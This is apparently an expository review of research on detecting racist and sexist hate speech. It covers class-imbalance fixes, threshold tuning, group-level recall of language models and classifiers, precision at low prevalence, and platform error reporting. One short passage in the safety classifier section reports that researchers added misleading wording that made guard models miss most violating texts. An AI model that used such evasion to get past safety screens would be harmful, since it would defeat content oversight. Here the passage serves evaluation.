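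A rough calculation can show whether the program also became better at telling the two kinds apart. Suppose the program's scores for hateful and offensive tweets follow two bell curves of equal width. The distance between their centers, in standard deviations, is

separation = z(recall) − z(false alarm rate)

where z(x) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share x of the area to its left. Moving the threshold changes recall and the false alarm rate but not the separation. The table applies this to the corrections that Alve and colleagues compared, with offensive tweets called hate as the false alarms.

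| Correction | Macro F1 | Recall on hate | Offensive tweets called hate | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 26.6% | 1.5% | 1.55 |
| Class weights | 74.5 | 48.5% | 5.0% | 1.61 |
| Oversampling | 74.0 | 51.7% | 5.8% | 1.61 |
| Undersampling | 68.7 | 70.9% | 14.8% | 1.60 |
| Offsets added after training | 74.8 | 51.7% | 5.5% | 1.64 |

The last row uses the same trained program as the first, with different offsets for each class. Its separation should be identical, so the gap of 0.09 shows how rough the calculation is. The separations for the other three corrections fall between these two values, so there is no sign that weighting or resampling made the program better at distinguishing hate speech. Alve and colleagues also tested a list of 178 phrases Davidson and colleagues released with their data. Flagging every tweet that contained one of the phrases gave a recall of 43.5%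 and a separation of 1.65, although the list may fit these tweets unusually well.

Undersampling had the lowest macro F1 of the methods Alve and colleagues tested, but it was the best method on the same dataset for Zhang, Hangya and Fraser. The amount of deleted data may explain the difference. Zhang, Hangya and Fraser got their best result with an imbalance ratio of 5, which keeps about half of the tweets. Alve and colleagues seem to have balanced the classes completely, which would keep only 17%.

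Nge and colleagues trained a larger model, gpt-oss-20b, on tweets from extremist groups. About 24% of the tweets were hateful, mostly implicitly. With SMOTE and class weights, accuracy fell from 0.757 to 0.695 and macro F1 rose from 0.483 to 0.566. Those scores imply that recall on hate rose from 6% to 31%, while the share of harmless tweets flagged rose from 2% to 18%. The separation between the classes was 0.43 before and 0.41 after, so here too the change looks like a lower threshold on a model that can barely tell the classes apart.

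Class weights help only a class that is rare in the training data. HateXplain is a dataset of posts from Twitter and Gab in which hate is the second-largest of three classes. On this dataset, weighting reduced the logistic regression model's recall on hate against women from 68% to 61%.

Weighting also made the probabilities less reliable. On the Davidson data, the average gap between the program's confidence and its accuracy rose from 1.9 to 5.4 percentage points. Alve and colleagues brought it back to 1.9 with temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one constant before turning them into probabilities. They conclude that this makes the probabilities usable again, but that is doubtful for the cost rule, because one constant makes all predictions more or less confident and can't undo a shift towards one class. Using an unweighted program and moving its threshold avoids the problem.

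More training data improved the program, but slowly. The weighted version's macro F1 was 68.7 with a tenth of the training tweets, 73.6 with half and 74.5 with all of them.

### Two-step classification

A two-step classifier might first separate abusive posts from harmless ones, then sort the abusive posts into hateful and merely offensive. Each step is simpler than the full task, and its classes are often more balanced. But a hateful post has to be classified correctly at both steps. If the first step finds 90% of hateful posts and the second correctly labels 60% of those, recall on hateful posts is 54%.

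Alve and colleagues tried this order on the Davidson data with class weights. Recall on hate was 46.7%, slightly below the one-step program's 48.5%, and macro F1 was practically the same. They also tried separating offensive tweets from everything else first. Recall on hate was then 48.5%, but macro F1 was a point lower, partly because the second step had not been trained on offensive tweets and could only label any that reached it "hate" or "neither".

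On HateCheck, a set of short test sentences, this second design found 42% of the hateful cases, compared with 31% for the one-step program. But it also flagged 34.5% of the harmless cases, up from 24.5%. The separation is 0.20 for both designs, and Alve and colleagues likewise attribute the gain to a shift in the threshold.

Language models can split the decision into questions without extra training. In *To Jev or Not?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) compared asking ten models for a direct verdict with asking them separate questions, such as whether a text targets a group and whether it is abusive. A fixed rule then combined the answers, usually by requiring a yes to both. On three datasets, asking separate questions significantly raised macro F1 in 6 of 30 comparisons and lowered it in 11.

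Most of the improvements came from fewer false alarms. One small model had called almost every comment hateful, and the separate questions corrected 1,255 of its mistakes. Requiring a yes to several questions can also cut recall sharply. The share of hateful texts that the model Laya found in one dataset fell from 55% to 28%, most often because it answered that the hostility wasn't intentional. The two commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol, found more hate on all three datasets but with lower precision, and neither had a significant gain in macro F1. The separate answers still let a moderator see which condition decided a verdict.

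### Experiments with tuned thresholds

The strongest evidence on thresholds comes from outside abuse detection. In *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail*, Musayev (2026) compared corrections for class imbalance on 45 two-class tasks, 30 of them artificial and none involving text. He chose each threshold on validation data to maximize F1 on the rare class. He also tuned the threshold after applying SMOTE, so his results show what SMOTE adds to threshold tuning alone.

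| Type of program | Gain in F1 from tuning the threshold | Gain in F1 from SMOTE and tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.044 | 0.005 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.057 | 0.036 |
| Random forest | 0.101 | 0.092 |
| Neural network | 0.035 | 0.170 |

Adding SMOTE to threshold tuning helped only the neural network. The other three models did better with tuning alone. The neural network improved enough that the average over all four still favors SMOTE with tuning, 0.076 to 0.059. A study that compared SMOTE only with the default threshold of 0.5 would have credited it with gains that can be had by changing the threshold alone.

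Threshold tuning helped most when the common class was 15 to 40 times the size of the rare one. It helped less when the ratio exceeded 100 to 1, probably because the validation data then had too few rare examples for choosing a threshold reliably. A program's calibration error didn't predict how much tuning would help.

Two entries in SemEval-2026 Task 9, a contest about polarization (hostility between groups), show the same difficulty with social media posts. Posts could have several labels, including "racial/ethnic" and "gender/sexual", but only 72 posts in the English training data had the gender/sexual label. If a developer sets aside a fifth of the data for validation, about 14 of those posts can be used to choose that label's threshold.

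Oguntade (2026), in *Not All Pretraining are Created Equal*, first searched for one threshold for all labels and then adjusted each label's threshold in steps of 0.01. In Swahili, macro F1 rose from 0.132 to 0.556 on the validation data, and the system scored 0.498 on the official test data. The model had evidently learned to rank the posts fairly well, but 0.5 was a bad threshold for its scores. In English, the best validation score rose from 0.245 to 0.464, but the test score was 0.341. Part of this gap may come from differences between the two sets of posts, and part from thresholds that fitted the validation posts too closely.

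*Aaron at SemEval-2026 Task 9* (Anampiu, 2026) combined tuned thresholds with class weights, the largest of which was 42, for the gender/sexual label in English. The paper reports that the weights raised macro F1 from 41.2 to 47.2, but it gives the same 5.98-point increase as the largest gain from threshold tuning, so it is unclear which of the two was responsible. F1 on the gender/sexual label was still only 0.32. On the racial/ethnic label, F1 was 0.51 in English, where 9% of posts had the label, and 0.80 in Swahili, where 36% did. Prevalence alone would explain some of that difference.

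### Synthetic examples from language models

New examples could teach a program things that changing its threshold can't, such as an unfamiliar stereotype or a way of being hostile without slurs. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, reports substantial gains from synthetic data, especially on implicit toxicity. It also reports that in one study of financial texts, each additional batch of synthetic examples helped less than the one before. Another limit it describes is that language models avoid writing some kinds of abuse, so the classes that most need examples may not get them.

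In the largest recent experiment, *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had eight language models write texts about 34 identity groups in the voices of 2,285 invented people, and used several automated judges to label the results. They selected 67,000 of the 791,000 texts for a training set balanced across the groups. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on this set raised its average F1 on four other datasets from 70.7% to 78.4%.

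This gain is much larger than any in the BERT experiments on class imbalance, and it appeared on data from other sources, so the model probably learned something useful. But the comparison is with the same model before fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much the model would have gained from 67,000 human-written posts or from a better threshold. Average F1 also doesn't show how much recall rose. Training on all the groups worked better for poorly detected groups than training on one group at a time, which suggests that some of what the model learns about one group helps it detect abuse of others.

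Synthetic posts can also differ too much from real ones. *ToxSyn-PT* (2025) introduced a synthetic Portuguese dataset on hate against nine minority groups. Models trained on either this dataset or social media posts did badly when tested on the other. A high score on synthetic test data is therefore weak evidence of high recall on a real platform.

Simpler augmentation did poorly in experiments by Nge and colleagues, who altered sentences by swapping in synonyms, adding typing errors and paraphrasing. On the Stormfront data, this lowered macro F1 for all five neural models. For gpt-oss-20b, the scores imply that recall on hate fell from 63% to about 49%.

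The word-counting program seemed to improve, with accuracy rising from 0.897 to 0.982. Its macro F1 was also 0.982, and the two scores matched on the other three datasets as well. These matches are unlikely unless the test data had equal numbers of hateful and harmless sentences, which the original data don't. Most likely, altered copies of training sentences ended up in the test data.

### Different scores choose different systems

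The choice of correction depends on which score a developer uses. On the Davidson data, the class F1 scores from Alve and colleagues give a weighted F1 of 89.3 without class weights and 89.1 with them, even though class weights raise the share of hateful tweets found from 27% to 48%. Macro F1 rises from 71.7 to 74.5 with class weights. In Zhang, Hangya and Fraser's results, oversampling also lowers weighted F1, from 90.5 to 90.3, and raises macro F1, from 74.7 to 75.6.

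Macro F1 and macro recall can also rank systems differently. The next table compares three systems that Nge and colleagues trained on the Stormfront data. The other columns are calculated from accuracy and macro F1, as before. "Corrected" means SMOTE with class weights.

| System | Accuracy | Weighted F1 | Macro F1 | Macro recall | Recall on hate | Harmless sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
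| gpt-oss-20b, standard | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.815 | 0.80 | 63% | 3% |
| Gemma-7B, standard | 0.911 | 0.903 | 0.733 | 0.70 | 43% | 3% |
| Gemma-7B, corrected | 0.863 | 0.879 | 0.735 | 0.82 | 77% | 13% |

The model gpt-oss-20b has the highest weighted F1 and macro F1, while the corrected Gemma-7B has the highest macro recall. The two versions of Gemma-7B have nearly the same macro F1, although one finds 43% of the hateful sentences and the other finds 77%. The version that finds 43% has the higher weighted F1.

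The comparison between gpt-oss-20b and the corrected Gemma-7B is also unfair, because the two raise very different numbers of false alarms. If developers lowered the threshold of gpt-oss-20b until it flagged 13% of harmless sentences, as the corrected Gemma-7B does, it might well find more than the corrected Gemma-7B's 77% of hateful ones, since its separation is 2.2 compared with 1.9. To test whether a correction has improved a program, developers can adjust the thresholds so that both versions flag the same share of harmless posts, then compare recall on each class.

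## Tests of current language models by target group

A prompted language model classifies posts from written instructions and needs no training set of labeled abuse, so a shortage of racist or sexist examples in such a set can't directly cause its misses. Its average score can still hide those misses, because the model may recognize hostility towards one group far better than towards another.

### Recall for ten groups

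*Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tests eight open models from 2025, four from Google's Gemma 3 family and four from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family. Most of the study concerns political bias, but one experiment measures how well the models detect hate speech against ten groups. The test set has 666 hateful and 666 harmless posts about each group, 13,320 in total, so all groups are equally represented.

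The models had to decide whether each post was hate speech against a named group. The researchers tried 30 differently worded prompts per group, giving 39,960 predictions for each combination of model and group. The table covers six of the groups and two of the models, and shows results from prompts without the political personas that the study also tried. The share of harmless posts flagged follows from the other figures because it equals recall × (1/precision − 1) in a balanced test set.

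| Group | Qwen3-4B: recall | Qwen3-4B: precision | Gemma-3-27B: recall | Gemma-3-27B: precision | Gemma-3-27B: harmless posts flagged | Gemma-3-27B: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGBTQ+ people | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.59 | 67% | 0.74 |
| Jews | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 54% | 0.71 |
| Black people | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 63% | 0.64 |
| Muslims | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 50% | 0.64 |
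| Christians | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 25% | 0.75 |
| Women | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 46% | 0.60 |

Qwen3-4B, one of the smaller models, finds 24% of the hateful posts about Muslims and 52% of those about LGBTQ+ people. With 666 hateful posts per group, each recall has a standard error of at most about 2 percentage points, so chance can't explain the gap. If the hateful posts about Muslims are subtler, that might explain it.

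Gemma-3-27B finds 96% of the hateful posts about LGBTQ+ people, but it also flags two thirds of the harmless ones. Its precision is therefore only 0.59, compared with 0.50 for flagging every post. The model's average recall over all ten groups is 0.74, but it misses four in ten hateful posts about women.

Gemma's recall is about as low for Christians as for women, but lowering the threshold would help more for Christians. AUC is the chance that a model gives a random hateful post a higher score than a random harmless one. It doesn't depend on the threshold, and guessing gives 0.5. For Christians the AUC is 0.75 and the model flags only a quarter of the harmless posts, so a lower threshold would find more hate with a moderate increase in false alarms. For women the AUC is 0.60 and the model already flags almost half of the harmless posts, so a lower threshold would add nearly as many false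 alarms as correct detections.

All eight models have their lowest AUC on either women or Black people. On women, none reaches an F1 of 0.67, the score a program would get by flagging every post. The models had to pick an answer immediately, though, and might do better if they could reason first.

### HateCheck

To find out whether a model treats groups differently, researchers need posts that differ only in the group they mention. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) presents a test set that is mostly built this way. It has 3,728 English texts, averaging about nine words, sorted into 29 tests. Each test checks one function, such as recognizing a threat or a misspelled insult. Eighteen tests contain hateful texts, and the other eleven contain harmless texts that resemble them, such as "I love immigrants" alongside "I hate immigrants".

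Most of the texts come from templates with a slot for one of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. The researchers chose the functions after reviewing earlier studies and interviewing 21 staff members at organizations that deal with online hate.

They ran the tests on two fine-tuned BERT models and two commercial services, Google's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. The table shows the share of texts each service classified correctly in six of the tests.

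| Test | Correct label | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit dehumanization | hateful | 98.6% | 10.0% |
| Slurs | hateful | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Words with spaces between the letters | hateful | 74.0% | 22.5% |
| Neutral mention of a group | harmless | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Negated hate ("No … deserves to die") | harmless | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| Hate speech quoted in order to condemn it | harmless | 15.6% | 79.8% |

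On the hateful tests, recall is the share of cases a model classifies correctly. SiftNinja's recall over all 18 hateful tests is about 9%, and it scores very well on the harmless tests mainly because it flags so little. Perspective detects most of the hateful posts but also flags nearly all the posts that object to hate.

HateCheck is better at identifying specific weaknesses in a model than at showing that the model works. It leaves out images, languages other than English and anything that depends on the surrounding conversation. It also leaves out humor, because people disagree about which jokes are hateful. Five annotators judged every text, and the researchers dropped those on which fewer than four agreed with the intended label. Agreement before this step was very high, with a kappa of 0.93, compared with 0.53 for the Arabic comments that Bazaid and Zubiaga collected. Real posts are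 harder to classify, so recall on them is probably lower.

A model's accuracy and precision on HateCheck also don't predict its accuracy and precision on a real platform, because 69% of HateCheck's texts are hateful. The texts have been public since 2020, so recent language models may have been trained on them.

### The same sentence about seven groups

The two BERT models misclassified more of the texts about women than of those about some other groups. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) checked whether current language models still do this. They ran HateCheck on four models in September 2026 and asked each for a label, a confidence score and a short rationale.

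Their main analysis uses the 421 templates that exist for all seven groups, 325 of them hateful. Let e(t, g) be 1 if a model misses hateful template t when it names group g, and 0 otherwise. With T hateful templates, the excess miss rate for group g is

excess(g) = (1/T) × Σₜ [e(t, g) − average of e(t, h) over the other six groups h]

Every group gets the same sentences, so a positive value can't come from harder wording.

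| Model | Macro recall, all of HateCheck | Hateful templates where changing the group changes the label | Excess misses for women | Excess misses for women, with a definition in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 6.2% | 4.4 points | 2.6 points |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 2.2% | 1.6 points | 1.5 points |
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 10.5% | 8.3 points | 6.7 points |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.9% | – | – |

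Hy4 missed 30 of the 325 hateful sentences when they were about women, a recall of 0.91. Its recall for the other six groups averaged about 0.99. This 8.3-point gap lowers average recall on hate by only 1.2 points (8.3/7), because women are one of seven groups, and macro recall by only 0.6 points, because hateful texts are one of two classes.

The overall scores are a misleading way to rank the models on detecting misogyny. DeepSeek has the highest macro recall but missed 16 of the sentences about women, while MiniMax has the lowest and missed only two. Other errors lowered MiniMax's score, such as flagging 27 of 173 texts that quote hate speech to condemn it.

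Wang and Song then compared the models' rationales for the same sentence with different groups in it. Hy4 labeled "I really can't stand women like you" harmless, describing it as personal dislike of an individual. When "trans people" replaced "women", it called the sentence hate speech based on gender identity. The researchers searched the rationales for phrases showing this contrast. In 22 of Hy4's 30 missed templates, the rationale for women treated the hostility as personal or denied that it targeted a group, while at least one rationale for another group cited protected status. DeepSeek's rationales showed the same contrast in 9 of 16 templates.

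This contrast is suggestive, but part of it follows from the labels themselves, because "it's only personal" is one of the few reasons that can be given for labeling a sentence harmless. The changed labels are stronger evidence than the written rationales, which may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

Adding HateCheck's own definition of hate speech to the prompt, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, didn't close the gap. It may have narrowed the gap, which fell by 1.5 points for Hy4 and 1.8 for DeepSeek, but neither change was statistically significant. The definition includes national and ethnic origin but not immigration status, and with it in the prompt, Hy4 missed 13 more hateful sentences about immigrants. Some of its rationales mentioned this omission. A platform that pastes its policy into a prompt could likewise lose recall on groups the policy doesn't list.

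A model with a macro recall above 0.95 usually matches HateCheck's labels, but it may still apply different standards to different groups. Using Hy4 to compare how much hate different groups receive would undercount hate against women by about 9% on sentences like HateCheck's. Some of the models' errors also reflect different definitions of hate. All four models got the same 26 texts wrong, and 24 of these were insults or threats against individuals or unprotected groups, which HateCheck labels as not hateful.

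All four models come from providers based in China, and the sentences are templates, so the results don't show how large the gap is for other companies' models or in ordinary posts.

### Commercial moderation services

Hartmann and colleagues sent over five million queries to five moderation services between March and August 2024. They compared the services on four datasets with roughly equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. The next table covers three of these datasets. The hate speech in Civil Comments is mostly explicit, SBIC focuses on implicit hate and stereotypes, and ToxiGen is implicit and largely machine-written.

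| Service | Recall, Civil Comments | Recall, SBIC | Recall, ToxiGen | Harmless texts flagged, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 92% | 75% | 48% | 7% |
| Google | 98% | 78% | 65% | 39% |
| OpenAI | 74% | 47% | 46% or 67% | 6% |
| Microsoft | 72% | 58% | 36% | 16% |
| Perspective | 79% | 45% | 25% | 1% |

OpenAI's recall on ToxiGen is uncertain because the published figures conflict. The audit gives a miss rate of 33.2%, but the accuracy of 70.3% and the false positive rate of 5.6% imply one of about 54%. The reported F1 also fits the higher rate, so recall is probably closer to 46% than to 67%.

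Every service has lower recall on the datasets of implicit hate speech. Perspective misses three quarters of the hateful texts in ToxiGen. Its AUC there is 0.83, so it ranks the texts fairly well, but the threshold is too high for them. A website that uses Perspective can change that threshold. Some of the misses are disputable, since two of the researchers read a sample and judged 7 to 12% of it not to be hateful, depending on the service.

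The audit's main comparison for target groups uses a version of AUC in which half of each test sample concerns the group and half comes from the whole dataset. On ToxiGen, Perspective scored 0.90 for women and 0.73 for LGBTQIA+ people. Microsoft's service scored 0.71 for women and did no better than guessing for LGBTQIA+ people, at 0.49.

Women were the best-served group overall in this audit. In the experiment by Debevc and colleagues, they were among the worst-served, and LGBTQ+ people were the best-served. The two studies used different datasets and systems, so there is no reason to expect the same ranking of groups everywhere. A platform would have to measure recall by group on its own posts with its own classifier.

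### Safety classifiers

Developers often run a smaller model alongside a chatbot to screen what users write and what the chatbot answers. *Poly-Guard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 of these safety classifiers and moderation services on more than 100,000 texts. The researchers extracted over 1,000 rules from the policies of platforms, companies and regulators, then used language models to write texts that break the rules and similar texts that comply with them.

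On the rules for social media, the 19 systems had an average precision of 70% and an average recall of 48%. For messaging and posting platforms, recall ranged from 1% for MD-Judge 1 to 85% for WildGuard, with 55% for Meta's Llama Guard 4. WildGuard's F1 and recall imply that it also flagged about 39% of the harmless texts. These figures are a poor guide to recall on hate speech because they cover every kind of violation, including misinformation and impersonation, which some of the systems don't try to detect.

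The systems averaged an F1 of 0.715 on Instagram's rule against hate speech and 0.273 on its rule against misrepresenting one's identity. Hate speech was clearly the easier category, but 0.715 is not impressive, because the data is balanced and flagging everything would score 0.67.

Llama Guard's average score improved across versions even as its score on hate speech fell between two of them. Its average F1 across 23 categories of Instagram's rules rose from 0.294 in version 1 to 0.605 in version 4, and its F1 on misinformation rose from 0.045 to 0.692. But its F1 on hate speech fell from 0.777 in version 3 to 0.734 in version 4. A developer who upgraded from version 3 for the better average would have got a slightly worse hate speech detector, at least on these texts.

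Deliberate evasion can reduce recall much further. Kang and colleagues took violating texts that five leading classifiers had all flagged and added wording designed to mislead the classifiers. Granite Guardian 5B then missed about 99% of the social media texts, while WildGuard missed 10% to 24%.

### Stronger models

Many of the systems in these tests are small, cheap or from 2024 and 2025. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) examined nine models, including several much stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. The models rated 5,990 social media comments on ten questions, such as whether a comment insults or dehumanizes a group. At least four people had already rated each comment.

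The study doesn't measure recall. It uses a Rasch model, a statistical method that separates the hatefulness of a comment from the strictness of the rater:

log(odds) = θ − δ − α − τ − β

The odds are those of the model choosing one answer over the next less hateful one. θ is the comment's hatefulness according to human raters, δ is how much hatefulness the question requires, α is the model's overall threshold, and τ is specific to the step between the two answers. β is an adjustment for the target group. If β is positive, it takes more evidence than usual for the model to call a comment about that group hateful.

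Of the 126 values of β for nine models and 14 groups, 82 differ significantly from zero. All nine models had a lower threshold for comments about Muslims, and most had a higher one for comments about gay people. For comments about Black people, the more capable models generally had higher thresholds and the less capable ones had lower ones.

The strong models in this study also treat groups differently. A higher threshold doesn't necessarily mean missed hate speech, because β is relative to each model's usual threshold, and in a separate comparison on 70 comments, all nine models called content hateful more readily than the median human rater. But across 33 models on the same comments, more capable models tended to have higher thresholds (a correlation of 0.52), so a newer model may not find more hate just because it is better at other things.

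The companies behind these models have since released stronger ones. Paschalides and colleagues tested one of them, GPT-6 Sol, but their results are for hate speech as a whole and don't show whether the gaps between groups have closed.

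## Detection on representative samples of posts, and the cost of false alarms

Hate speech is far more common in research datasets than on social media. It makes up 69% of HateCheck, and *NaijaHate* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues, 2024) reports that it makes up 31% of English hate speech datasets. Random samples of tweets usually contain less than 1%. A detector that rarely flags harmless posts can therefore look precise on research datasets and still be wrong about most of the posts it flags on a real site.

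### Precision at low prevalence

Suppose a detector finds 80% of racist posts and wrongly flags 1% of all other posts. If π is the prevalence of racist posts, then

precision = 0.80π / (0.80π + 0.01(1 − π))

The table applies this to a million posts.

| Prevalence | Racist posts found | Other posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 96,000 | 8,800 | 92% |
| 1% | 8,000 | 9,900 | 45% |
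| 0.1% | 800 | 9,990 | 7% |

The prevalence in the first row is about the same as that of racism in the Waseem and Hovy data, and the prevalence in the last row is realistic for a single kind of hate speech on a large site.

It's easier to see what happens by looking at the ratio of correct flags to false ones:

correct flags / false flags = (recall / false-alarm rate) × π / (1 − π)

The first factor is 80 in every row, but the second falls from 0.136 to 0.001, so precision falls too. To keep precision at 92% when prevalence is 0.1%, developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.007%, or one harmless post in 14,000.

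The gpt-oss-20b model that Nge and colleagues trained found 63% of the hateful sentences from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and flagged 3% of the harmless ones. A recent estimate is that 0.19% of English tweets are hateful. If the model had the same detection and false alarm rates on those tweets, its precision would be 4%, meaning that only 4% of the tweets it flagged would be hateful. Its precision would probably be somewhat higher in practice, because harmless Stormfront sentences are harder to classify than ordinary tweets.

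### When recall carries over

Recall, unlike precision, doesn't depend on prevalence, but it carries over to a new site only if the racist posts there resemble those in the test set. Keyword searches make that unlikely. Rahman, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2021), in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, point out that a dataset collected with a list of "hate words" leaves out all the hate speech that doesn't use them. If s is the share of a site's hateful posts that contain a search term, then

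recall on the site = s × recall on posts with a term + (1 − s) × recall on the rest

The Nigerian data in NaijaHate suggest that the share of hateful tweets containing a search term can be very small. Only 3 of the 49 hateful tweets in a random sample contained one, compared with about 92% of those in the sample collected by keyword. If a detector had a recall of 0.80 on hateful tweets with a term and 0.30 on the others, its recall on Nigerian Twitter would be about 0.33, but its recall on a test set built by keyword would be about 0.76.

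Recall also changes when a model encounters hate against targets missing from its training data. A model trained only on tweets about Fulani herdsmen, a frequent target of hate in Nigeria, did badly on other kinds of hate, such as misogyny. False-alarm rates change too. A model trained on US posts gave very high hate scores to a Hausa greeting meaning "How are you", because one word in the greeting looks like an English antisemitic slur.

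Yin and Zubiaga report that macro F1 most commonly drops by 20 to 40 points when researchers test a model on a different dataset. Some of that drop may come from differences in prevalence, so we can't use it to work out how far recall fell.

### One day on Twitter

The best evidence on real posts comes from three studies in which Manuel Tonneau and his coauthors labeled random samples of tweets. The studies share several authors, and two use tweets from the same day, so they aren't independent replications.

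In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) took all 375 million tweets posted in 24 hours in September 2022 and drew 20,000 at random for each of eight languages and four countries where Twitter users mostly write in English. Three people labeled each tweet. On average 0.7% were hateful, and the share ranged from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. Political, racial and gender groups were among the most common targets. In the German sample, two thirds of the hate speech was political, while in India 41% was about religion, mostly against Muslims.

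The researchers measured detectors by average precision, which is a detector's precision averaged over all levels of recall as its threshold drops from the strictest setting. The next table gives the results for Google's Perspective, the best detector in most of the samples.

| Sample | Research datasets | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|
| English | 59% | 10% |
| German | 54% | 19% |
| Spanish | 51% | 34% |
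| French | 40% | 38% |
| Arabic | 19% | 10% |
| India | 62% | 43% |

Across all models and samples, average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on research datasets and 9.4% on random tweets. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that testing on research datasets greatly overestimates real-world performance. That's correct for precision, but much of the drop occurs because hateful posts are a smaller share of the random tweets. A program that scored posts at random would have an average precision equal to the share of posts that are hateful, which is 69% in the English HateCheck and 0.7% in these tweets.

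In most of HateDay's samples, the 10% of tweets with the highest scores contained 70 to 90% of the hateful ones. If that share is 80%, precision at that threshold is 5.6% and the false-alarm rate is about 9.5%. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, the detector would have a precision of 79% on a dataset where 31% of posts are hateful. So the low scores on random tweets don't by themselves mean that detectors are worse at recognizing hate there.

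The detection models are still not good enough to delete posts automatically. No threshold gave both precision and recall above 50% in any of the 12 samples. Many false alarms were tweets that contained insults or swearing but did not attack a group. On average, such tweets made up 32% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets.

The researchers also looked at which hateful tweets the best detectors failed to rank in their top 1%. Hate about gender was overrepresented among these misses in 7 of the 12 samples, and hate about race was underrepresented in 8. This fits the lower recall on sexism that several programs had on the Waseem and Hovy data. The evidence is weak, though, because 7 of 12 is barely more than half and the Kenyan sample had only 31 hateful tweets in total.

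*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection to 540,000 tweets and applied Twitter's policy, which is narrower and doesn't cover political groups. On average, only 0.29% of tweets were hateful under this policy, with 0.19% in English and 0.60% in French. Most of this hate concerned race, ethnicity or national origin, with gender second, so sexist hate speech probably made up no more than 0.15% of tweets. The random English sample of 30,000 tweets contained 58 hateful ones.

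Perspective was again the best of the conventional detectors, with an average precision of 11% in English and 2% in Turkish. GPT-5.1, a predecessor of OpenAI's GPT-6 models, had high recall but very low precision.

High accuracy means even less at such low prevalence. *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-4o was 97.7% accurate on 133 posts from the social network Bluesky. Only three of the posts were hateful and GPT-4o missed two of them. A program that flagged nothing would have had exactly the same accuracy. (Three posts are far too few for estimating recall, and these weren't a random sample.)

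### The rising cost of recall

Moderators have to review more posts to reach higher recall. In NaijaHate, Tonneau and colleagues trained detectors on Nigerian tweets and tested them on a random sample of 30,000, of which 49 (0.16%) were hateful. They calculated how many tweets moderators would have to review to reach a given recall. Nigerian users posted about 920,000 tweets a day in 2023, and at the sample's rate about 1,500 of those would be hateful.

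| Share of tweets reviewed | Tweets reviewed per day | Recall | Hateful tweets found per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,200 | 60% | 900 |
| 10% | 92,000 | 76% | 1,140 |

Moderators would read about 10 tweets for each hateful one in the first 1%. To find the next 240 hateful tweets, they would read another 82,800, or about 345 for each. The figure of 345 is very rough, because the extra 16 points of recall correspond to eight tweets in the sample. If a platform instead deleted everything the detector flagged, raising recall from 60% to 76% would make sense only if leaving up a hateful tweet were hundreds of times as bad as deleting a harmless one.

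### Error rates that platforms publish

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online services to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The largest platforms must break these indicators down by official EU language. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) quotes a later regulation that specifically calls for "accuracy, precision and recall for automatically removed content" and a description of how the platform calculated them.

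The first reports in the new common format cover the second half of 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) compared eight platforms' reports in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*. The reports don't include the last column of the table, which is calculated from the other three with the formula used earlier to determine which class RoBERTa's scores belonged to.

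| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations in the test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% |
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
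| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |

A system that removed nothing would match YouTube's accuracy. YouTube's recall is so low that Google may have defined the term in an unusual way. Snapchat's figures can't all describe the same set of decisions, because its precision and recall imply an accuracy of at least 88%.

The implied shares also make the recalls impossible to compare. If 96% of the posts in TikTok's test data broke the rules, the company didn't use a random sample of posts. It may have used posts that its systems or users had already flagged, in which case its recall of 94% leaves out every violation that neither had flagged. Facebook's recall was much lower, at 52%, but perhaps only because its test data were more representative.

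None of these figures is specific to racism or sexism. According to *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025), platforms must sort their moderation decisions by type of illegal content or broken rule. But they only have to report error rates overall and by language, and the figures that Trujillo and colleagues compile include none by type of abuse. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages, and Pinterest gave no breakdown by language.

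Outsiders can sometimes measure a platform's recall. For the 2026 study, Tonneau and colleagues checked 706 hateful tweets five months after users posted them. Only 144 (20%) were gone, and users may have deleted some of those themselves. Twitter's recall on hate speech was therefore at most 20%, not counting anything it removed in the first ten minutes, before the researchers collected the tweets.

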